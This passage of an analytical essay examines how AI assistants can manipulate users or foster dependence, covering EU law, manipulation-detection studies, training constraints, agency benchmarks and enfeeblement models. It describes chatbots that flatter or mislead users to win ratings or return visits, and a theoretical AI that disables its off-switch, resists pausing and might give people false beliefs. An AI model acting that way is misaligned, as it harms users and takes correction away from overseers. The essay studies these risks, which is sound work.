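Official classifications also tend to assume that someone intends the manipulation. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss manipulation under malicious use, beside fraud and cyberattacks, and put risks to human autonomy separately, under systemic risks. Malicious use is a suitable heading for someone who uses a model to mislead voters, but not for a chatbot that manipulates users when its developers only wanted better ratings.

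### Asking people how they want to be changed

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation, and they use meta-preferences to help tell them apart. By this test, the assistant may influence Ana in ways she wants. She might welcome becoming more patient with her aunt but object to being made to care less about her. The test has two advantages over definitions of manipulation: it allows for differences between people, and it can rule out changes that involve no trick. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also consider asking users about their meta-preferences, but see limits to doing so.

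One limit is that the answers can change too. If a year of the assistant's drafts loosened Ana's rules about influence, the looser rules can hardly justify that influence. We could decide between the old and new rules by asking how she wants such rules to change. But the same year may have affected that preference too, and the problem recurs at every further level.

Always using Ana's first answer would stop this regress but bring back the problem of lock-in. Using her latest answer would reward an assistant for loosening her rules. Requiring both answers to permit the influence is safer, but it lets either version of Ana block changes the other might want.

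The regress would matter less if higher-level preferences changed slowly, as the *PRISM-X* participants' views of how an AI should behave seem to have done over two years. But the participants hadn't spent that time with an assistant trained to change those views, and people may hold firm views about AI in general while making exceptions for the one they use.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an assistant with norms suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This gives a standard for judging influence that doesn't rest on the preferences of the person being influenced. Professions already have such norms. A solicitor who drafts a will, for example, should normally refuse a large gift in the will unless the client takes independent advice, however fond of her the client has become. The rule doesn't depend on the client's wishes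 about being influenced, so the solicitor can't escape it by changing those wishes. Over decades, though, assistants could influence the people who negotiate the norms.

### What European law forbids

The European Union has turned part of this debate into law. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that meet all of the following conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
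2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a company can't defend itself merely by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. But the first condition contains the word "purposefully", which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* connects with intent. If that means a human designer's intent, a chatbot that learnt to flatter by trial and error might not be covered unless its flattery also counted as deceptive. If it means intent in the behavioural sense used by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, the chatbot could be covered. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* regards covertness as a useful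 indirect measure of manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Loneliness is not on that list, although companion apps are well placed to exploit it.

The law is poorly suited to slow changes in what people want, because it requires a decision that went wrong. Ana made hundreds of small decisions, each well informed. The harm must also be significant. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, by the law firm CMS, lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Ana's loss of fluency hardly counts as any of these while the assistant keeps working.

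Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found about six months later that nobody had announced any enforcement action. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, each case needs its own assessment and the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but these additions do not concern dependence.

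### Measuring manipulation in conversations

Researchers have built many automated detectors of manipulative language and have usually tested them on simulated conversations or debates. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, checked whether such detectors pick out the conversations that change people's minds. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday question and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

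The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions. Some versions had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and some used a personal profile of the participant. One harmful aim was to increase dependence. For example, when the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, a person who said they felt lonely might get a chatbot that tried to become the only place they turned to.

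Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. When the researchers asked language models to predict the shifts directly, the predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models systematically overestimated the change and others underestimated it.

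Even a perfect forecast of belief change would not identify manipulation, because honest teachers change beliefs too. Shen and colleagues recognise this and separate whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. They think its wrongness depends partly on how vulnerable the user is and how reversible the result is. Their experiment measured beliefs just after one conversation, so it can't show whether participants went on to rely on the chatbot.

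A follow-up study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when the influence is revealed. All 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw an interface that labelled the chatbot's tactics during the conversation, highlighted the wording involved and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. On average, their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants without the interface.

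This supports the view that manipulation gets much of its power from being hidden. It also contrasts with the studies of biased writing suggestions, where warning people in advance didn't help. Specific explanations at the moment of influence may work better than a general warning, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version on 12 people, most ignored a detailed panel beside the chat and preferred short labels under the messages. The chatbot was also pushy enough that participants often recognised its purpose without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

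Every participant in the main experiment faced a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show whether people would also have discounted good advice if the interface had wrongly labelled it. The researchers had also given the chatbot a definite aim, which the interface could expose. An assistant that picked up habits from millions of ratings may have no comparable aim.

Sharma and colleagues' grading instructions for Claude's conversations exclude several things that could look like distorted values, including helping someone articulate values they already held and correcting a factual mistake on which a moral view depended, if the person's view then adjusts naturally. Under these exclusions, an assistant that had only taught Ana something true about herself or about letters wouldn't count as distorting her values. But the grader must also attribute the distortion to the AI's influence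 within a single interaction, so a gradual change of values over a year of drafts would never qualify.

### Four assistants

The tests are easier to compare if we apply them to the same cases. Leila asks an AI tutor to help her get better at maths and enjoy it more. The tutor tells her at the start that it will give hints and explain methods instead of supplying answers. After a term, she likes algebra.

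Marcus talks every evening to a companion app that takes his side in every quarrel and suggests that his friends don't understand him. Its developers trained it on users' ratings. He believes it is giving him an honest opinion.

Priya asks an AI office assistant to merge two spreadsheets each week. The merge takes three clicks, but when she asks how to do it, the assistant tells her the process is complicated and best left to the assistant. The company kept this version of the assistant because people came back to it more often.

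Ana now has a better assistant. Its developers score it only on the quality of its letters, as judged by outside readers, so changing her would not raise its score. It answers her questions truthfully and offers to correct her drafts instead of writing the letters for her. In the first week it warns her that she will get out of practice if she stops writing. She thinks this over and still asks it to write full drafts.

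In the table, "pass" means that the test finds no objection to the influence.

| Test | Leila's tutor | Marcus's companion | Priya's assistant | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Pass: she sought the change and can stop | Doubtful: he can leave, but it weakens his other ties | Fail: it keeps her from taking the task back | Pass at first, then less clear as stopping gets harder |
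| Bypassing reason | Pass | Doubtful: praise sways him, but he still deliberates | Doubtful: she reasons well from false information | Pass |
| Hidden exploitation of weakness | Pass | Fail: he takes flattery for honesty | Fail: it exploits her ignorance | Pass |
| Inducing a mistake | Pass | Fail: he wrongly thinks he is always right | Fail: she wrongly thinks the task is hard | Pass |
| Indifference to good reasons | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
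| Incentive, intent and covertness | Pass: it changes her openly | Fail if it flatters as a means to ratings | Fail if it evades as a means to return visits | Pass: her change is a side effect |
| Harm | Pass | Fail if he loses his friends | Small | Disputed |
| Meta-preferences | Pass | Depends on whether he wants flattery | Fail for nearly anyone | Pass, unless she wanted above all to keep her skill |
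| Article 5 | Pass | Fail only if all four conditions hold, including significant harm | Probably a pass, because the harm is small | Pass |

Leila's tutor withholds answers so that she can learn the method, and tells her so, while Priya's assistant withholds the method so that she will keep asking for answers. A simple rule against withholding would be mistaken because it would treat both the same way. The law would probably still ignore what Priya's assistant does, because each lost opportunity to learn means only a few extra clicks for her. If many programs treated her this way, the losses could add up without any single product causing significant harm.

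Ana's assistant passes every test for manipulation, but she can still become dependent on it. Huang and Vishnoi's skill model, in which the loss on a piece of work is the squared distance from perfection, shows how. Suppose Ana's skill is 0.8 and the assistant's is 0.9. Her letters have a loss of 0.04 and its letters a loss of 0.01, so she is right from the first day that its drafts are better by her own standard. If she went back to writing her own letters, the loss on each would rise by 0.03. A year later, her skill has fallen to 0.5 and her loss has risen to 0.25, so going back would raise the loss on each letter by 0.24. That is eight times the original increase, although she never held a false belief and her standard never changed.

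The assistant doesn't pressure Ana to give in to her reluctance to make an effort. It is just available and good at writing letters. If she thought every evening that she ought to write the letter herself, and gave in every evening, she would be acting against her better judgement, which is a mistake on Noggle's account. But the assistant wouldn't have manipulated her into it. We can also suppose that she considered the warning and decided that better letters were worth the lost practice.

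Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so autonomy is not simply the absence of manipulation. Ana's case suggests that a person can also lose some autonomy without being manipulated. Nobody manipulated her, but she now has less control over whether her letters get written.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes requirements that go beyond avoiding manipulation. The more power a system has over people's preferences, the more it should have to show that those people endorse its influence on reflection, know about it, and can contest and reverse it, and that they are doing well by independent measures. Ana's assistant has trouble meeting only the reversibility requirement, and perhaps the one about independent measures. But glasses and insulin pumps are also hard to give up,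 so a developer can't treat all irreversible reliance as wronging the user.

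## Design rules that limit how far an assistant changes its user

Ana's assistant can pass every test for manipulation and still leave her unable to manage without it. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit how much an assistant changes its user, by writing the limit into its training objective.

### Five constraints

Kanwal and Tran give the fullest list of such limits. In their model, a person's preferences θ_t and beliefs b_t change at each step, as does the outside world. These changes depend on the assistant's action a_t, which training shapes, and on the interaction structure m_t, which designers choose. For Ana, a_t might be a finished draft, and m_t a button that offers one on every blank page. The assistant chooses the policy with the highest estimated well-being over the person's whole path τ, among those that meet five constraints.

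| Constraint | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh | Conflict between the person's layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | Looking back from the end, the person would not much prefer some alternative that was available |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step | Preferences stay near where a baseline policy would have left them |
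| Epistemic integrity | E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t), for each belief that feeds into preferences | Factual mistakes do not grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula | The less certain it is what the person wants, the more the assistant keeps their options open |

Here s_t is the situation the person faces, γ discounts later conflict, and T is the time of the final judgement. The designer sets the limits ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max. Influence is the distance d between the preferences expected under the assistant's policy π and those expected under a baseline policy π₀:

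Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

Measuring inner coherence requires estimating which action fits each layer of Ana's preferences. In the first months, Ana wants a draft so that she can be done by nine, but she is also committed to writing her own letters, so the measured conflict grows. It stops growing if the assistant stops drafting or if her commitment fades. Kanwal and Tran give the example of long working hours that undermine a commitment to family, where they would revise the goal of earning more and keep the commitment. However, the formula measures only the disagreement, regardless of which layer changes. An assistant close to its limit could therefore meet the constraint by making Ana's commitment fade faster.

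Reflective endorsement depends on θ_T, the person's preferences at the end. Looking back from state B, Ana wouldn't swap her year of drafts for any other year she could have had, so her year satisfies the constraint. The constraint rules out outcomes that people come to regret, but not dependence that they endorse. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a window of time instead. A window covering Ana's whole year would include her early objections, but the same rule would let Tomasz's early refusal to dictate block help that he later likes.

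Epistemic integrity is stricter than a ban on lying. Ana may like the drafts partly because she believes she could go back to writing whenever she wanted. That belief becomes less accurate as her skill fades, so the assistant would have to tell her. Ana's improved assistant did warn her, and she still chose the drafts. Because the condition covers each relevant belief at every step, it could also forbid the temporary simplifications that teachers use, such as telling a young child that you can't take five from three.

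Empowerment under uncertainty would protect Ana most in the early months, when her preferences conflicted and were still changing. Once she has come to like the drafts, her requests and ratings are consistent, so the assistant has little uncertainty about her preferences and the rule no longer constrains it. Of the five rules, only the influence budget would still clearly limit dependence that she endorses.

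### What an influence budget allows

Ana's taste for drafts can be measured on a scale from 0 in state A to 1 in state B. The baseline is an assistant that leaves her alone, with which she would have stayed at 0. If drafting raises her taste by 0.1 each month, the monthly gaps between her taste and the baseline add up to 2.8 after seven months and 3.6 after eight. A budget of 3 therefore runs out in the eighth month.

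Holding her taste steady at 0.7 doesn't help, because each further month adds another 0.7. To stay within a budget of 3, the gap can average at most 0.25 over a year, or 0.025 over ten years. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget therefore permits hardly any lasting change, even good change. If the baseline were no tutor, Leila's liking for algebra would eventually exhaust any budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education, which would allow for this change. By the same reasoning, a developer could compare Ana's assistant with a human secretary. But Ana might have come to like delegating to a secretary too, and then the gap would be small and the assistant could take over.

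The designer must therefore decide what counts as inaction, the difficulty raised earlier. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline suits limits on manipulation but fails people who are already heading further into addiction or violence and may need some intervention to protect their agency.

The formula also has two gaps that a designer would want to close. First, Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the baseline at each step, so it treats a sudden jump and a slow drift to the same place alike. Second, Δ compares average preferences. If an assistant were equally likely to make someone love or hate writing, the average could match the baseline even though the person was certain to change. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would detect this. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point and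 have not run it on real or simulated users.

### Charging for shifts

A penalty is more flexible than a cap, because the assistant can still change someone if the benefit is large enough. The 2022 recommender simulation by Carroll and colleagues worked this way, in three steps:

1. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, so that it could predict how tastes would develop under a new recommender.
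2. They estimated how the same users' tastes would have developed "naturally".
3. They scored every recommendation by the user's tastes at the time, by their original tastes and by their natural tastes, and trained the recommender on a weighted sum.

In symbols, the recommender maximises the expected total of

r_t(u_t) + ν₁ r_t(u_0) + ν₂ r_t(u_t^nat)

where r_t(u) is how much someone with tastes u would value the item chosen at step t, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weights. Ideally, natural tastes would be those of a user who could see and take in all the available content unaided. Carroll and colleagues approximated them with a recommender that showed random items. It is hard to think of an equivalent for letters, since an assistant that drafted at random would be no more natural than one that always drafted.

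If we use Ana's scores and take being left alone as the natural course, a month of drafts in state B is worth 3 − 2ν₁ − 2ν₂, and a month of her own letters in state A is worth 1 + ν₁ + ν₂. If both weights are 1, these values are −1 and 3, so the assistant leaves her alone. If the weights add up to less than two thirds, the assistant takes over, provided there are enough months to make up for her early displeasure. If the developer first measures her tastes when she is already in B, the drafts are worth 4 a month and her own letters 1, even with both weights at 1, so the penalty keeps her dependent.

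Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. The penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 but reduced engagement somewhat. When they repeated the training using only the learnt model of users, as a real company would have to, the penalty still raised the true combined score from 3.36 to 15.52. The learnt model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true score, although it ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly. The method also needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices. For example, it would have to distinguish Ana's request for a draft on an evening when she is tired from a change in her taste.

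Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty also penalises harmless preference shifts. They favour it as a cautious rule for cases where nobody can say which shifts are good.

### Taking away the gain

Instead of making a shift expensive, a designer can make it worthless to the assistant. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's preferences are an example. Their method has the designer choose a default action ā, predict how the delicate part Z would develop after it, and score every candidate action a as if Z had developed in that way:

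U(a) = return from a, with Z held to the values it would have had under ā

In one example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns it 1 and the short route earns it 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them to get the higher reward. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates its return as if the person were still on the short route, even after a push. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route.

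If the default is to leave Ana alone, she stays in A in the calculation. The assistant therefore counts each month of drafts as −2, although she would actually soon rate it +3, and leaves her to write the letters herself.

In the ice-cream problem, an agent that finds the person already in the river, perhaps after a random slip of its own, takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think people would often want this. The same behaviour is less comfortable in Ana's case. One version of the method fixes preferences at their current value at each decision. If a broken wrist had moved Ana into B, the assistant would then keep drafting her letters, as it would under myopic reward.

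The larger weakness is side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unplanned effects on it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove this. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people think critically despite influences from many directions. Ana's wish to write her own letters wasn't stable, because ordinary good service was enough to shift it. Her improved assistant already gains nothing from changing her, so a path-specific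 objective would add no protection.

A designer also has to know what to mark as delicate. If a company rewards an assistant for the number of drafts people request and protects only their preferences, the assistant still earns more reward when Ana's skill fades, because someone who can't write a letter requests more drafts. Experiments alone also can't reveal the effects that the method needs over more than one step, so the designer must add assumptions or use a simulator to work out how the user would have developed.

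### Asking later

Delayed feedback requires much less modelling. The developer asks people to rate an answer after they have lived with its consequences, so the score for an action at time t comes from the person's state at t + k, where k is the delay. This would record the regret of the man who rated a message highly but within an hour regretted sending it, as long as he answered the later request for a rating.

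As with final reward, the delay turns Ana's objection to the first takeover into approval. But her answer depends on whether she keeps using the assistant during the delay. If the developer withdrew it for a month before asking, she would be back in A and would object again. Asking after a break would therefore be a better check on dependence than asking after uninterrupted use. However, the break would annoy the users it is meant to protect, and some would switch to a competitor.

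A late rating is also harder to learn from. If Ana says in December that it was a good year, a developer can't tell which of her hundred or so drafts to reinforce. People who gave up on the product may never answer. OpenAI's promise in 2025 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction was a step towards this kind of feedback.

### Protecting what a person can do

An assistant that protected people's abilities and options, regardless of what they currently wanted, would have no reason to make them easier to please. Much of the research on this approach starts from a 2005 definition by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who measured an agent's "empowerment" by how strongly its actions can influence later states of the world.

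Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace this with a measure based on goals. The AI doesn't try to learn which goals a person has. It considers a wide set of goals that the person might have, and for each goal g it calculates C(g), roughly the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, with later success counting for less. The person's power, in bits, is

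I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

summed over the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has 3 bits. The AI combines the power of everyone affected, giving most weight to those with least, and then tends towards actions that raise the long-term total. It doesn't always take the top-scoring action, because the measure will probably miss something important about power.

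Suppose the designer lists two goals for Ana: that her aunt receives a good letter, and that her aunt receives a good letter in Ana's own words. With the assistant available, the first is certain. If a year of using its drafts cuts her chance of the second from 0.9 to 0.5, her power falls from log₂(1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits to log₂(1 + 0.25) = 0.32 bits. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep her in practice, even if she no longer cares about the second goal. If the designer lists only the first goal, her power doesn't fall and that reason disappears, so the choice of goals matters as much here as the choice of baseline did for the influence budget.

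C(g) also includes the assistant's help, so depending on that help doesn't reduce a person's power while the help lasts. To fix this, Heitzig and Potham propose making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people's power. With a 1% chance of failure, Ana's prospects of sending any good letter would be 0.999 if she could still manage unaided nine times in ten, and 0.995 if she could manage only half the time. This small difference is a weak reason to preserve her skill, but the reason becomes stronger over a long horizon, since a 1% risk every month adds up to about 70% over ten years.

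Dependence can also make an assistant harder to switch off. In one of Heitzig and Potham's results, the AI usually disables a button that would destroy it. It leaves a pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often, or to lose too much power without its help. The more Ana relied on such an assistant, the more reason it would have to stop her pausing it. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when this made people's goals easier to attain. They are unsure whether this is undesirable, since by their measure it increases people's power overall.

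In one compromise, the AI gradually learns which goals a person has and gives those more weight. This would make it more useful to Ana, but it would also bring back part of the original problem, because her measured power would rise if she came to want things that were easier to get.

Heitzig and Potham's paper is purely theoretical, but Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, have tested a simpler idea with programmers. Their assistant learns to fill in the predictable parts of a program and stop where a real decision begins. For each point in a program that somebody has already written, the method selects the longest continuation that a language model finds sufficiently likely:

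i* = the largest i for which −log π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

A token is a word or part of a word, π̂ is the language model's probability, and a higher η allows longer suggestions. The assistant then trains on those continuations, without user ratings. When another language model played the programmer, this training raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over more conventional training.

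Eighteen people then tried the assistant and an untrained version for 15 minutes each, and fourteen preferred the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version. Its suggestions were about half as long, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. This is encouraging because people here preferred the assistant that did less. Ellis and colleagues tested the participants without an assistant before the two trials but not afterwards, so we can't tell from the study whether the method protects skill. Beginners may need to practise the parts that experts find predictable. An assistant like this would complete Ana's greetings and her hopes that everyone is well, then stop when she had news to tell. If her letters became more formulaic over the years, it would complete more and more of the text.

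### Recording reasons as well as choices

Most of these proposals treat a preference as a position on a scale, with no record of why the person holds it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this is why AI systems and institutions confuse values with cravings, fads and social pressure. They recommend "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. They argue that written principles don't solve the problem, because a bare instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

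One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult choices. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, and keeps only the considerations that matter to them as more than a means to something else. At first, Ana might have said that when she reads over a letter, she looks for something only she would have written. After a year, she might say she cares that her friends hear from her regularly.

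Edelman and colleagues then want an account of whether a new value improves on an old one. The new value could correct an error or omission, or it could help a person decide when each of two competing values should take priority, as respect for the listener can help someone choose between honesty and tact. If Ana explains that her care over phrasing used to leave friends waiting for months, she has named an omission that the new value corrects. If she can only say that she no longer thinks about the phrasing, her change looks more like drift. Two people who approve equally of their dependence could therefore get different results, even though their approval ratings would be the same.

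However, the test favours people who are good at explaining themselves. It would treat a harmless change, such as Parfit's loss of interest in being a poet, as drift, while a fluent person can give a reason for almost any habit. Edelman and colleagues warn that long conversations make it hard to distinguish what users would have said unprompted from what a model suggested and they accepted. An interview by a language model runs the same risk. Edelman and colleagues describe the whole approach as "still mostly theoretical".

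### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it blocks | Good influence it may also block | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence budget | Large or lasting departures from the baseline | Lasting learning, or recovery from addiction, unless the baseline includes it | None |
| Shift penalty | Shifts whose benefit doesn't cover the charge | New interests that the person would welcome | Simulated users |
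| Path-specific objective | Changing people as a means to reward, but not as a side effect | Deliberate help with a change the person wants, such as coming to enjoy exercise | A toy problem and simulated users |
| Delayed feedback | Harm that people regret by the time they are asked | Help that people still resent when asked | OpenAI has said it will weigh long-term satisfaction |
| Human-power objective | Loss of goals that the person could have attained | Help with giving up an option for good, such as a gambling account | None, only mathematical results |
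| Training to stop at decisions | Taking over choices that are hard to predict | Useful ideas the person would not have had | 18 programmers in one session |
| Thick models of value | Treating a habit or craving as a value | Harmless changes that people can't explain | Interviews about values |

A developer could combine several of these rules. For example, path-specific training would remove the assistant's gain from changing Ana's wishes, while a power objective would give it a reason to preserve her skill. Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules keeps real users capable over months of use.

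### Benchmarks for human agency

Developers could at least check how today's assistants behave. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of behaviour that should support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in the world. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. A second model marked the assistants' replies out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. The averages below are percentages of the maximum score and cover 25 assistants from five developers.

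| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average | Notable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something essential | 24.2% | 62–81% for the four newest models, under 10% for 12 older ones |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% | xAI 50.6% |
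| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, OpenAI 26.1%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 models 89–94%, Claude 4 models 12–24% |

The newest models in these results, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old, so the scores don't describe the best current assistants. But they do show that support for agency doesn't always improve as models become more capable. Anthropic's models had almost always kept social boundaries, but a newer generation mostly stopped doing so. When asked to make an important decision, a typical assistant expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

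To check the marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the grading model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The disagreement is understandable because several of the criteria are debatable. For example, an adult who knowingly wants an AI companion may not think that a refusal supports his agency. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

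Each test is a single message, and the users in the learning test have asked not to be given the answer. Ana, by contrast, asks for the whole letter, so an assistant could get full marks on all six behaviours and still write it for her every week. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend extending the work to repeated conversations, which could include a user asking for her fortieth letter. The test designers would then have to decide whether the best reply was to write the letter, offer to help her write it, or ask whether she still wanted to be able to write one herself.

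## From approved reliance to enfeeblement

Whatever the best reply to Ana's fortieth request may be, one woman's letters are a small matter. Researchers who worry about enfeeblement fear that the same thing will happen to most people in most of what they do. People would lose the ability to run their own affairs, or to tell whether machines were running them well, and would be content at every step. The argument has four premises:

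1. Using an assistant increases people's wish to rely on it.
2. Relying on it erodes the skills they would need to do without it or to judge its work.
3. Once they approve of relying on it, they stop making the complaints that might have led someone to change course.
4. Beyond some point, the lost skills are hard to recover.

If all this is true of enough tasks, including those involved in self-government, people will become enfeebled and few will ask for change.

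Randomised experiments support the claim that using an AI assistant makes people want to rely on it more, at least when the assistant is flattering or warm. But the experiments measured this effect over only a single session or a month.

Evidence that skills erode comes from people at work as well as from short trials with programmers and students. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After twelve weeks of working with AI, their detection rate without it was 21% lower than before, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Park and colleagues also cite research on airline pilots, whose hand-flying skills held up well but who declined in the mental skills that automation had fully taken over.

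Losing the ability to judge the assistant would be worse than losing the ability to do its work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people who hand over financial planning, career decisions and relationship advice to AI may stop being able to recognise bad recommendations. This is plausible, but researchers have tested it much less than the loss of ability to do the work.

Almost by definition, people who approve of an arrangement don't complain about it. Claude's users, for example, often gave high ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs. But users' complaints are only one way to find a problem. Ana's aunt could complain, and the endoscopists' decline showed up in detection rates, which a hospital can track whether or not any doctor feels less capable.

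The claim that the loss is hard to reverse is the weakest of the four. It rests almost entirely on mathematical models.

### How a loss could become permanent

In Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation, everyone moves over time toward either doing everything themselves with full skill or delegating everything and having no skill left. Both outcomes are stable, and small initial differences can determine which one a person reaches.

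For someone exactly as skilled as the assistant, the boundary between the two lies where the share of tasks they delegate is

p = (1 − A) / (1 − A + ΔA)

where A is the assistant's skill and Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ = 2, the value used in most of the paper's examples, and an assistant at 0.5, the boundary is at a third of all tasks. With an assistant at 0.9, it is at about 5%. People with less skill than the assistant tip over at least as easily. If Ana starts with a skill of 0.8 and gives a 0.9 assistant more than about one letter in twenty, she will eventually give it all of them. A better assistant is therefore more likely to cause the loss, and its early benefits also hide the loss for longer.

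Under the same equations, Ana can escape the trap, because it exists only when people let recent results decide how much to delegate. If she instead delegates a fixed share p of her letters, her skill settles at (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp), however little she starts with. Writing four letters in five herself would bring her skill to 0.67, and writing half of them would bring it to 0.33. To recover this way, she would have to accept worse letters than the assistant could write.

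The model also assumes that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, so people who start out less skilled than the assistant always end up doing worse with it than they would have without it. This result doesn't follow if the assistant is better than any human could become. People may still lose the skill, but their work needn't suffer while the assistant is available.

Park and colleagues reach a bleaker conclusion. In their model, a person's or society's capability H grows through practice at the rate

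c (H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D)

where D is the share of tasks delegated, c is a constant, and ε is a small capacity to relearn from nothing. Because growth depends on existing capability, those who have lost nearly everything recover slowly. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

But this formula is the same for somebody who has forgotten a skill and somebody who never had it, so a person who stops delegating relearns as fast as a beginner learns. Beginners learn well enough with teachers, so recovery is very slow only if the teachers, textbooks and training programmes have gone too, which Park and colleagues represent by a low ε. In their simulations, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cut the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28.0.

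Park and colleagues' model also predicts that human capability will collapse abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert level. Based on benchmark scores, they put GPT-4 at 86% in March 2023. If those scores measure capability as the model defines it, the collapse should already be visible in the professions that use AI most. They acknowledge that the threshold and the irreversibility of the collapse are hypotheses derived from the model, and that nobody has yet observed either.

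### The trust trap

People can go on trusting an assistant while it serves them worse and worse, if they judge it by how well it matches them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model how this could happen with values. The user's values V and the assistant's picture M of them affect each other, as in the simplified version used earlier, but conditions in society now also favour some set of values E. At each step:

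M(t+1) = M(t) + λ [V(t) − M(t)]

V(t+1) = V(t) + α [M(t) − V(t)] + w [E(t) − V(t)]

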